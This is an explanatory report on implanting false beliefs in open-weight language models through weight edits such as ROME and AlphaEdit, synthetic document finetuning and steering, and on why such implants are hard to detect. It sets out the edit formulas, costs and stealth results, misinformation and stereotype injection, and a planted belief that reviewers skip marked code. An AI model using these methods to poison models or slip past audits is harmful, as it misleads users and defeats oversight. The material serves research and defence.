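# Implanting False Beliefs in Open-Weight Language Models, and Detecting Them Afterwards

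## What counts as a false belief in a language model, and how one can be put there

Implanting a false belief in a language model means deliberately changing the model so that it answers and acts as if a false claim were true. Researchers have trained models to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, and have tried to make them treat the Berlin Wall as a hoax by Western intelligence services. They could do this because they had the models' weights, the stored numbers that determine how a model turns input into output, and many other people have those weights too.

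An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people can study, modify and share these weights on their own machines, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor make sure that anyone installs a fix. With a closed model, outsiders usually send text to the company's servers and get text back, while the weights stay on those servers. Open-weight models can also be capable and popular. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute put the best of them four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over three million downloads a month for OpenAI's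 gpt-oss-120b alone.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are mostly words and parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the vector using the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of this. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other through it, but it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the two parts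 of a layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, a final table of weights converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. If the text so far is "To bake a cake, preheat the oven to", an ordinary model should score 350 well above 450.

Activations are the numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. They are specific to that text and are discarded afterwards, whereas the weights stay the same from one text to the next. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for editing models, notes that research on editing has largely settled on this picture. It implies that one can interfere with a model by changing either its weights or its activations.

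### Three ways to intervene, and why a prompt is different

A knowledge edit directly changes a few of a model's weight matrices in order to alter one fact. The editor specifies a subject, the model's current answer, and the answer it should give instead. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how deeply implanted claims take hold, uses the example of changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. The software looks for a layer that seems to store the fact, then calculates a change that makes the model give the new answer for that subject, without training it on any text.

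Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of texts. The model predicts each text token by token, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. If the texts are false, the model gets better at predicting falsehoods. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), another language model first writes thousands of news stories, textbook passages and academic papers that all treat the chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of these documents per claim and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, along with a short tag at the start of each false document, kept the model from mentioning the false claim in answers to unrelated questions.

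Steering changes a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. Whoever runs the model adds a chosen vector to the activations, typically in the residual stream, and later layers use the modified activations as input. The effect stops when they stop adding the vector.

The easiest way to introduce a false claim is to write it into the system prompt, the text that an operator places ahead of a conversation. This leaves the model itself unchanged, and its answers usually reveal where the claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When the model's answers agreed with a false fact, they almost always named the prompt as the source. When a false claim is implanted in the weights instead, the model presents it as its own knowledge, without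 naming a source.

Fine-tuning can make a model act as if it already knew a fact that is only in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger went on to fine-tune the same model on documents about roughly ten thousand false facts, with each document stating its fact in a tag at the top. They then prompted the model with new facts of the same machine-written kind in the tag. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact without mentioning the tag 86% of the time, compared with 9% before the training.

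### What "belief" means, and why researchers argue about it

In this report, a belief is a model's consistent tendency to answer and act as if a claim were true. This definition assumes nothing about consciousness. Sutradhar and Roger use the word the same way, and the definition is sufficient for most experiments on implanted beliefs.

Philosophers may well want a stricter definition of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats belief as an internal state that represents the world and is defective if it isn't true. A daydream also represents things, but being untrue doesn't make it defective. On this view, behaviour is at best evidence of belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that the field has no rigorous account of what such a state would be in a language model, and proposes conditions it would have to meet. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*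 (2021) concedes that models may not believe things as people do, but defends the word on the grounds that stricter definitions also exclude many beliefs that real people hold, which seems right.

A model may behave as if a claim were true because it is role-playing rather than because it believes the claim, and a few questions won't necessarily reveal which. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was the rival model Qwen, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Yet when they gave it elaborate scenarios from a test of honesty, such as one about a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House, telling it once that it could stop role-playing was almost always enough. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably did change what the model believed about itself.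 Gemini might instead have been following its system prompt, as it is trained to do, but they doubt this because it dropped the claim more easily when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They expect the same uncertainty about whether fine-tuned models believe a claim or are role-playing.

Even without role-play, a model can have some of the tendencies that make up a belief and lack others. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Probably the only good way to answer whether the model believes the law is to list what it does in each situation.

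Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how often the tendencies occur together in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per setting, they gave a model 16 different requests, including requests for probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. It could for highly capable models, with predictions that put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, but the predictions were much worse for weaker models.

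That is decent support for talking about beliefs in strong models. But the models had reached these judgments themselves, on uncertain matters. An implant that contradicts everything else a model has learned may be much less coherent, as the gravity example suggests. Smolin and Wilder also ask whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, one running copy of it, or a persona it has taken on. They found that a model's beliefs shift while it reasons. Two conversations with the same model can therefore end with different beliefs, which makes a single answer weak evidence of an implant.

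### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues deal with this by separately measuring three components of belief depth, which is how far an implanted belief behaves like ordinary knowledge. The cake claim illustrates each component.

The first is *generality*, or whether the model uses the claim when nobody has asked about it. The researchers have the model write software for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe, and check what temperature it uses. They also ask about heat safety rules in commercial bakeries, and for a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run because heat affects how long they last. A model that had only memorized a sentence could recite "450°F" on request and then write 350°F into the oven software.

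*Robustness* is whether the model keeps asserting the claim under pressure. The researchers tell the model that someone has just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also ask it to find the error in a passage that recommends 450°F, have a second model argue with it for four rounds, or let it reason at greater length. Longer reasoning does not always correct the false belief. In one transcript, a larger Qwen model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

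The third part, *internal representation*, is tested with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to tell whether a statement is true. The researchers train it on general knowledge and then apply it to statements about cakes. If the implant resembles knowledge, the probe should class 450°F as true and 350°F as false. This provides a check on the behavioural evidence, since a model could learn to act on a claim while still representing it as false. However, a probe may pick up on some quirk of the training documents, and Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference between an implant and real knowledge does not prove disbelief.

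In their tests, SDF came closest to passing on all three counts, while prompts and knowledge edits fell well short.

### Four classes of false claim

How hard a claim is to implant depends on what the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 claims into four classes, and Sutradhar and Roger use the same classes. Two of the classes depend on the knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's original training text ends.

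| Class | What the model's training says against the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Basic science or history contradicts it | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | It sounds plausible, but technical knowledge contradicts it | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Reports of a recent event contradict it | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
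| After the knowledge cutoff | Nothing | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |

The cake claim counts as egregious. In its full version, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Every claim comes with a similar background story, several paragraphs long, that adds supporting detail and answers awkward questions the claim alone would raise.

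The Berlin Wall hoax is also egregious, and it is the clearest conspiracy theory of the 24. It has to displace much well-documented history. A conspiracy theory about an event after the model's training cutoff would have no such history to displace, so it ought to be much easier to implant. It would also be harder to recognise as an implant, because unaltered models often already favour the false version of such events. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events, which made it more plausible that the events had never happened.

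### Who implants false beliefs, and what "telling" would mean

Most of the people who publish on implanting false beliefs are safety researchers. One use is to create a model organism, a model deliberately given a bad trait or a false belief so that researchers can study it or see whether an auditor finds the flaw. Another is to make tests more reliable. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, and making it believe that nobody is testing it might prevent this. Researchers have also tried to overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible errors. Outside safety work, people edit models to correct facts that the models get wrong.

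Other people could use these methods too. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to remove safeguards, and changing what a model says about history takes the same kind of access. PoisonGPT, a doctored model that a security company put online in 2023, was a public warning that others could do this. But most of the evidence about implants comes from people who made the implant themselves, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of how often it happens.

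Could anyone tell? That runs three questions together, and an answer to one may be no help with the others.

One question is whether somebody has altered the model. Comparing its weights with the developer's original can answer this without revealing any implanted claims, but it would not detect steering, which leaves the weights unchanged.

A user may well notice that a model insists on 450°F, but the wrong answer alone does not show that someone implanted it deliberately, because models also make plenty of mistakes that nobody planted.

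It can also be hard to tell who implanted a false belief. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. The weights contain no record of who altered them, and many people may have had the chance to do so before a user downloads the file.

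## Experiments that rewrite a single fact in the weights

Changing one fact in a model requires working out which of its billions of weights to change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed a solution that most later editing methods build on. They treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is *is in the city of*, and the object is Seattle. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, say with Paris.

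Plenty of misinformation fits into a single subject-relation-object triple, but a conspiracy theory fits badly. If an editor makes "a hoax" the object for the Berlin Wall, the triple still leaves out who staged the hoax, why, and how they fooled the people who lived beside the wall.

### How ROME finds a fact and overwrites it

To find where a model keeps the object, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, several times on the same prompt. They first ran it normally, then added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which often made the model get the answer wrong. Then they repeated the noisy run with a single activation restored to its value from the normal run, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

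Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the MLPs and little through attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers then copies the result to the position where the model predicts the answer.

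An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first, together with a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a new vector called the *key*. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce another vector, the *value*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. W can be read as a lookup table that takes the key for "Space Needle" and returns a vector carrying facts about the Space Needle. Unlike an ordinary table, W stores all its facts in the same numbers instead of in separate cells.

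Rank-one model editing, or ROME, changes W so that one key produces a new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k∗ is the subject's key. The software runs the model on short random openings that end in the subject's name, and averages the keys it finds at the last token.
- v∗ is the new value. The software searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that also change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
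- C summarises the keys that the layer normally produces, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, turns the change away from directions that many other keys use.
- Λ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W gives now, scaled so that the edit closes it exactly.
- The small ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it is "rank one", meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. Of all the changes that send k∗ exactly to v∗, this one gives the smallest total squared error on the layer's other keys and values.

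A toy case with two-number vectors makes this concrete. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns whatever it receives. The key is (1, 0), so W currently gives (1, 0), and the editor wants (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1), and the edit is:

```
Ŵ = | 1  0 | + | -1  0 | = | 0  0 |
    | 0  1 |   |  1  0 |   | 1  1 |
```

The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1) because it is at right angles to the edited key. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to give (0.6, 0.8), now gives (0, 1.4). It overlaps the edited key by 0.6, so it picks up 0.6 of the change. If (1, 0) stands for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for another Seattle landmark, the edit has unintentionally changed the landmark's location too. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so they can overlap much less, but they still overlap. *Efficiently Quantifying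 and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the unwanted side effects of editing mainly to such correlations inside the model.

In the original tests, a single edit did little damage. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false edits, and tried 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one practically every time, and in 96% of rephrased prompts. For neighbouring subjects that should have kept the true answer, the true answer remained more probable 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. When they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model also described him as "known for inventing the first vaccine", a claim that was not part of the edit.

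ROME edits one fact at a time and in only one direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and warns that people could use it to add malicious misinformation.

### Editing many facts

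*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that ROME's successor, MEMIT, changes several layers and can handle batches of edits a hundred times larger than other methods could. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that, mathematically, ROME fits one new fact exactly, while MEMIT finds the closest overall fit to many. MEMIT still treats "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate edits.

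Side effects accumulate with repeated editing. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as researchers made 2,000 successive edits to one model, both ROME and MEMIT increasingly damaged neighbouring facts and made the model forget earlier edits. With MEMIT, the model forgot only about a third as many edits as with ROME.

To deal with overlapping keys, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and allows only changes that come to zero when multiplied by any of those keys. Such changes lie in the null space of the keys. In the toy case, if the editor wants to protect (0.6, 0.8), the change must point along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the protected key. Leaving aside a term that keeps the change small, the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), and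 (0.6, 0.8) stays where it was. But (0, 1), which the plain ROME edit did not move, now gives (0.75, 0.25) because it was not protected. Protecting that key as well would make any edit impossible.

A real layer has far more room, and the method clearly helps. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, Fang and colleagues found the false answer more probable than the true one in 99% of cases, against 66% with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got the same result. However, they also found that the score for neighbouring facts on that model fell from 89 to 69%, so the mathematical guarantee evidently does not reach everything a user would want to protect. The gains were uneven on newer families of models. When they kept going to 10,000 edits, performance began to degrade at around 5,000, and large-scale editing also weakened the models' refusals of unsafe requests.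 (AlphaEdit is also an editor that failed the belief-depth tests of Slocum and colleagues.)

None of this bothers someone who wants to plant a single lie.

### Editing as an attack

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2026), first posted in 2024. They used five safety-trained models: Llama3-8b, two versions of Mistral-7b, Alpaca-7b and Vicuna-7b. All are small and old by current standards. They compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer and with *in-context editing*, which just puts the false claim in the prompt.

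The false claims came in two kinds. Everyday ones included "Vaccines contain microchips". Specialist ones used rare technical terms from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics, as in "Osteoblasts impede myelination", which says that bone-building cells hinder the coating of nerve fibres. Three scores give the percentage of answers that match the false claim in meaning:

- *Efficacy* uses the standard question, "What do vaccines contain?"
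- *Generalization* uses a rephrased one, "What is claimed to be contained in vaccines?"
- *Portability* uses a question that requires the model to carry the claim over, such as "What do immunizations contain?"

ROME's results on the five models, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Everyday: efficacy | Everyday: generalization | Everyday: portability | Specialist: efficacy | Specialist: generalization | Specialist: portability |
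|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| Mistral-v0.1-7b | 85 | 40 | 55 | 83 | 43 | 17 |
| Mistral-v0.2-7b | 73 | 54 | 53 | 58 | 49 | 13 |
| Alpaca-7b | 45 | 32 | 23 | 53 | 38 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7b | 75 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 61 | 13 |

Before editing, these scores were mostly close to zero, so the edits work. Chen and colleagues conclude that specialist misinformation is harder to implant than everyday misinformation. That's true of Llama3-8b on every score, but across the five models the average generalization scores for the two kinds are almost the same, and Alpaca and Vicuna repeated specialist falsehoods more readily than everyday ones. The consistent gap is in portability, where the average is 50% for everyday misinformation and 16% for specialist misinformation. Perhaps a small model has learned fewer other ways to refer to an osteoblast than to a vaccine.

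The generalization question is also flawed because an honest, unedited model could answer "microchips" when asked what people *claim* vaccines contain. This may partly explain why Llama3-8b gave the false answer to 10% of the rephrased everyday questions before any editing.

In-context editing usually did best, reaching 99% efficacy on everyday claims with the older Mistral, but it relies on a prompt, which can't be distributed in a weights file. Fine-tuning one layer of Llama3-8b roughly matched ROME's efficacy on everyday claims and had higher portability, at 86% versus 72% for everyday claims and 62% versus 29% for specialist ones. But on both Mistral models, fine-tuning did much worse than ROME.

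### One biased sentence, and the answers around it

Chen and colleagues also injected stereotypes, such as "Poor performer in math is female", and then asked unrelated questions. Each question described two people without giving enough information to choose between them. For example, if a woman and a man are late for a board meeting, what is the gender of the secretary? The researchers counted "unknown" as unbiased and any definite choice as biased.

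Using ROME to inject a single gender stereotype into Llama3-8b raised the share of biased answers from 64% to 86% for questions about gender and from 30% to 51% for questions about race. The share also rose for religion and sexual orientation but hardly changed for disability. These figures are averages over five stereotypes, each injected separately. Fine-tuning had similar effects, but putting the stereotype in the prompt left answers to other questions nearly unchanged.

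Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic loss of fairness, but every one of these edits replaces "unknown" with a definite answer, so the model may have learned mainly to stop saying "unknown". The score can't distinguish new prejudices from a greater readiness to guess. Either way, the edit affected much more than the sentence it was supposed to change, as happened with the overlapping key in the toy case.

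### Passing benchmarks is not the same as being undetectable

An attacker would want the edited model to seem normal, so Chen and colleagues tested Llama3-8b on four standard benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. After a ROME edit that injected misinformation, its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 62.4% to 61.1%, and its score on school mathematics stayed at 99.6%. Edits that corrected an error left scores just as close to the original, so the scores couldn't be used to tell malicious edits from helpful ones either.

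They call this high stealthiness, and a company that ran only those benchmarks before adopting a model would miss the edit. But none of the four benchmarks tests what vaccines contain, and an edit to one fact ought to pass a test about other facts. The fairness benchmark in the same study easily detects the biased edits, even without a question that targets them. ROME's rank-one change also leaves a pattern in the weights, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

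The greater worry is that almost nobody checks for such edits. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on the dangers of editing, that ROME alters a single matrix, at most 1% of a model's weights, and can be run with free software. With MEMIT, changing ten facts in a seven-billion-weight Llama model takes under three minutes. People can then upload the edited model to model-sharing platforms without anyone verifying what they changed.

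An edited model can also pass its false facts to other models in conversation. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024) tested this with Vicuna, LLaMA 3 and Gemma. The researchers trained a model to be more persuasive, edited false facts into it, and had it talk to unedited models. According to a summary by Youssef and colleagues, the falsehoods spread more successfully as the conversations went on, and lasted longer when the unedited models saved the chats and consulted them later.

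The persuasion training makes it hard to say how much the edit contributed. The experiment also leaves the weights of the unedited models unchanged. They repeat a false claim they read in the conversation, much as they would if it were in their prompt. But for them to repeat it, the edited model has to maintain the claim over several turns of discussion, which requires more than answering one question.

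### How shallow the edits are

Someone who learns that Lionel Messi has left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami will also change their mind about which league he plays in and which country he lives in. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects and introduce six tests for them.

One of their edits gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. After the edit, the model should also identify Prince as Carminowe's sibling. It should include Carminowe's profession when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings, and name Carminowe when asked for a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. It should also name Carminowe when the question uses Prince's full name. It should still know about Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, and its answer about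 who his mother is should not change.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only follow-up questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand. Even so, models edited with ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND averaged 38 to 66% over the six tests. They always scored at least 87% when the question used another name for the subject, and did worst when it required inference. This casts doubt on the portability score in the editing-attack study, because asking about "immunizations" instead of "vaccines" is close to using another name for the subject.

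Facts about famous subjects were even harder to edit. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the edited model passed 54% of the logic tests for randomly chosen subjects but under 6% for popular ones. They suggest this is because so many other facts depend on a popular subject.

On the original LLaMA, putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" beat ROME by 29 points, so the model could often draw the inferences when the prompt stated the claim. When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer only about a fifth of the time. More often it said something like "unknown" or gave an unrelated answer. A user who asks questions related to an edited fact may therefore get unhelpful answers more often than answers based on the original fact.

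Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that model editing itself is at fault. After an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model completes both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed badly on negated prompts like this, on all four datasets. The methods also did much worse when the model was asked whether the new claim was true or false, so the answer was no longer "English".

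Even putting the "not" into the edit made little difference. They argue that this is because the edit ties a name to a word, largely regardless of the words between them. That follows naturally from ROME's method, which takes its key from the end of the subject's name and searches for whatever value makes the target word likely. In their view, this narrow targeting makes the edit both precise and shallow, so better tuning won't fix the shallowness.

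The old fact also tends to survive elsewhere in the model. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama3-8B and then placed text about the original answer before the question. When that text was a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the model reverted to that answer in 55% of cases after a ROME edit and 73% after an AlphaEdit edit. These rates overstate how often an ordinary edit would fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases that had already shown the problem. They attribute the reversion to attention in later layers, which the edit did not change. This attention brings the original answer back into the residual stream, where it can outweigh the new one.

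### Were the high scores ever real?

A different criticism concerns how researchers measure success. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited answers to ordinary quiz questions into models and then graded the models like any other question-answering system. Earlier work had reported success rates of around 96%, but in this test six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat.

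Much of the difference comes from two practices in the older tests. The first is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer as it generates, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. The second is cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer. Without this cutoff, edited models often continue into repetition or nonsense. Asked about April Fools' Day, one correctly answered "April 1st" but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". In a controlled test on Llama-3-8b, ROME's score fell from 95% to 48% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own.

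The headline average understates the methods that matter most here because it includes GRACE (1%) and WISE (22%), which store new facts in added components. ROME alone scored 59% on Llama-2-7b-chat and 69% on Llama-3-8b. A falsehood that the model repeats two times in three is good enough for many purposes, and Yang and colleagues still think editing has advantages worth pursuing. But after 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate was about 0.1%, so building a conspiracy theory out of hundreds of separate ROME edits looks hopeless. Yang and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit, which is better protected.

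Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, but standard scores for edits don't cover that reasoning. *CRANE* (2026) tests edits on reasoning models that also handle images and finds failures that these scores miss. It proposes having another model read the whole chain of reasoning and judge whether the edited fact supports the answer. In one case judged this way, the success rate was zero.

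*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains models on chains of reasoning and reports better results than earlier methods on rephrased questions and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Its method also handles facts written as ordinary text, with accuracy above 80%, where methods built around triples failed.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists twelve open problems, including whether language models have beliefs to edit at all, so higher scores alone would not answer its criticisms. Model editing takes its goal from philosophers' accounts of how a rational person revises beliefs, and it is not obvious that a model should meet that standard. Someone spreading a rumour about vaccines doesn't need to meet it, and may only want the model to answer "microchips" when asked what vaccines contain. Making a false story hold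 together under further questioning takes more than swapping the object of one fact. The more promising reply to the critics returns to training on text, which partly achieves this.

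## Experiments that train a model on false documents

A knowledge edit changes which word a model associates with a name, whereas synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on many documents written as if a false claim were true. If thousands of documents use 450°F as the correct oven temperature, learning that false temperature helps the model predict all of them, so the model should connect the claim to much more than one question about ovens.

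### Writing a world where the claim is true

Safety researchers had already used made-up documents as one ingredient in larger experiments when Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, studied the method in its own right. Slocum and colleagues later built their study of belief depth on the same procedure, which has four steps:

1. Write a description of a world in which the claim is true.
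2. Have a language model list the key facts in the description and the kinds of document that might mention each one, such as news articles or academic papers.
3. Have it write many documents of each kind, then criticise and revise them.
4. Fine-tune the target model on the documents, as if they were more of the text it originally learned from.

One of the descriptions is a fictional account of financial traders who unconsciously set their prices by the Fibonacci sequence. In it, a Dr. Elena Marconi discovers this in 2018, and the invented evidence includes an Oxford analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans from Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions became 23% more accurate. A description of a conspiracy theory could likewise include the culprits and motive, which a knowledge edit has to leave out.

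The documents average about 500 tokens, so a set of 40,000 comes to about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues estimate that generating one set costs about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. Training adds to the cost, but the total would hardly deter anyone with a motive to implant a false belief.

The training also doesn't have to adjust every weight. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrices and trains a small correction to each. Their corrections normally had rank 64. With rank-one corrections, the kind of change that ROME makes, a single pass through the documents worked much less well, but ten passes again produced strong implants. Low rank alone therefore probably doesn't explain why ROME's edits are shallow, although LoRA usually corrects many matrices and ROME changes only one.

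### Consistency and variety matter more than credible sources

Some of the evidence that the documents need to agree with one another comes from a bug. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents substantially strengthened the implanted beliefs. About two months later, they found that the model that wrote the first drafts had never seen the description of the false world, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

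Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the false documents affect belief. They started with documents that were vague, contradicted the false story in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude improve one feature at a time. The trained model's belief rose substantially when Claude removed the contradictions or made the documents state the claim more directly. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect.

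The apparent authority of the sources hardly mattered either. The researchers rewrote the documents so that every person and institution was famous and credible, then so that all were fictional, and then with no names or affiliations. None of these changes affected belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents blander, so the cause is unclear. Earlier research had suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking sources, and that effect may exist in other settings.

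The variety of the training documents affects how well a model can use the false claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as the others when asked about the claim directly, but much worse when a question depended on it indirectly. Repetition seems to be enough to teach a model to state the claim, but the model needs training documents that present it in many settings before it will use it in new ones.

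Models typically came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set worked as well as training once on 40,000, but egregious claims needed the larger set. One egregious claim was that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment such as "ignore the below code". When the researchers cut the set to 2,000 documents but kept the training the same length, belief in this claim on direct questions fell from 80% to 50%.

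### Most false claims take hold

Wang and colleagues implanted twelve false claims, four at each of three levels of plausibility. Several could be used as disinformation. One was that the Jeju Air jet that crashed at Muan in December 2024, killing 179 people, had landed safely. Another was that the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare had survived the attack that in fact killed him. One of the least plausible was that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. The researchers worked mainly with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, but also with Llama 3.3 70B and R1 Distill 70B, which have open weights.

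The four tests made it progressively harder for the model to pass by repeating a phrase. Two were multiple choice. In another, the model answered an open question, and a second model judged whether the answer fitted the true or the false version of events. The hardest test gave the model full descriptions of both versions and asked which was more likely to be true.

The trained models accepted most of the claims, but not the most egregious ones, and scores on the side-by-side test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a partial replication on Llama 3.3 70B with 10,000 documents and a false claim about honey going bad. The trained model scored between 48 and 78% on the four tests, while the unaltered model scored close to zero on almost all of them. The post estimates from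 the original charts that models scored about 45 to 80% on egregious claims after a similar amount of training.

Wang and colleagues also tried to overwrite dangerous knowledge. They trained models on false instructions for making weapons and drugs, then used a prompt with 400 examples of compliance to overcome the models' refusals. The models almost always gave the false version. One described a petrol bomb made of orange juice, baking soda and mint leaves. The true instructions may still have been in the weights, but this prompt did not bring them out.

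### How SDF compares with a good prompt and a good edit

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two easier methods, system prompts and AlphaEdit. They used each method to implant their 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one claim per copy of the model. To give system prompts a fair chance, they had Claude write 20 for each claim, all as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

AlphaEdit accepts only single facts, so the researchers split each description into clauses and turned every clause into a separate edit. An edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is too vague for the model to connect with the rest of the story. But if the edit also includes the state, the year and the topic of the vote, the key that AlphaEdit calculates for the edit's subject reflects those extra words too. Making many differently worded edits of each clause did not reliably help.

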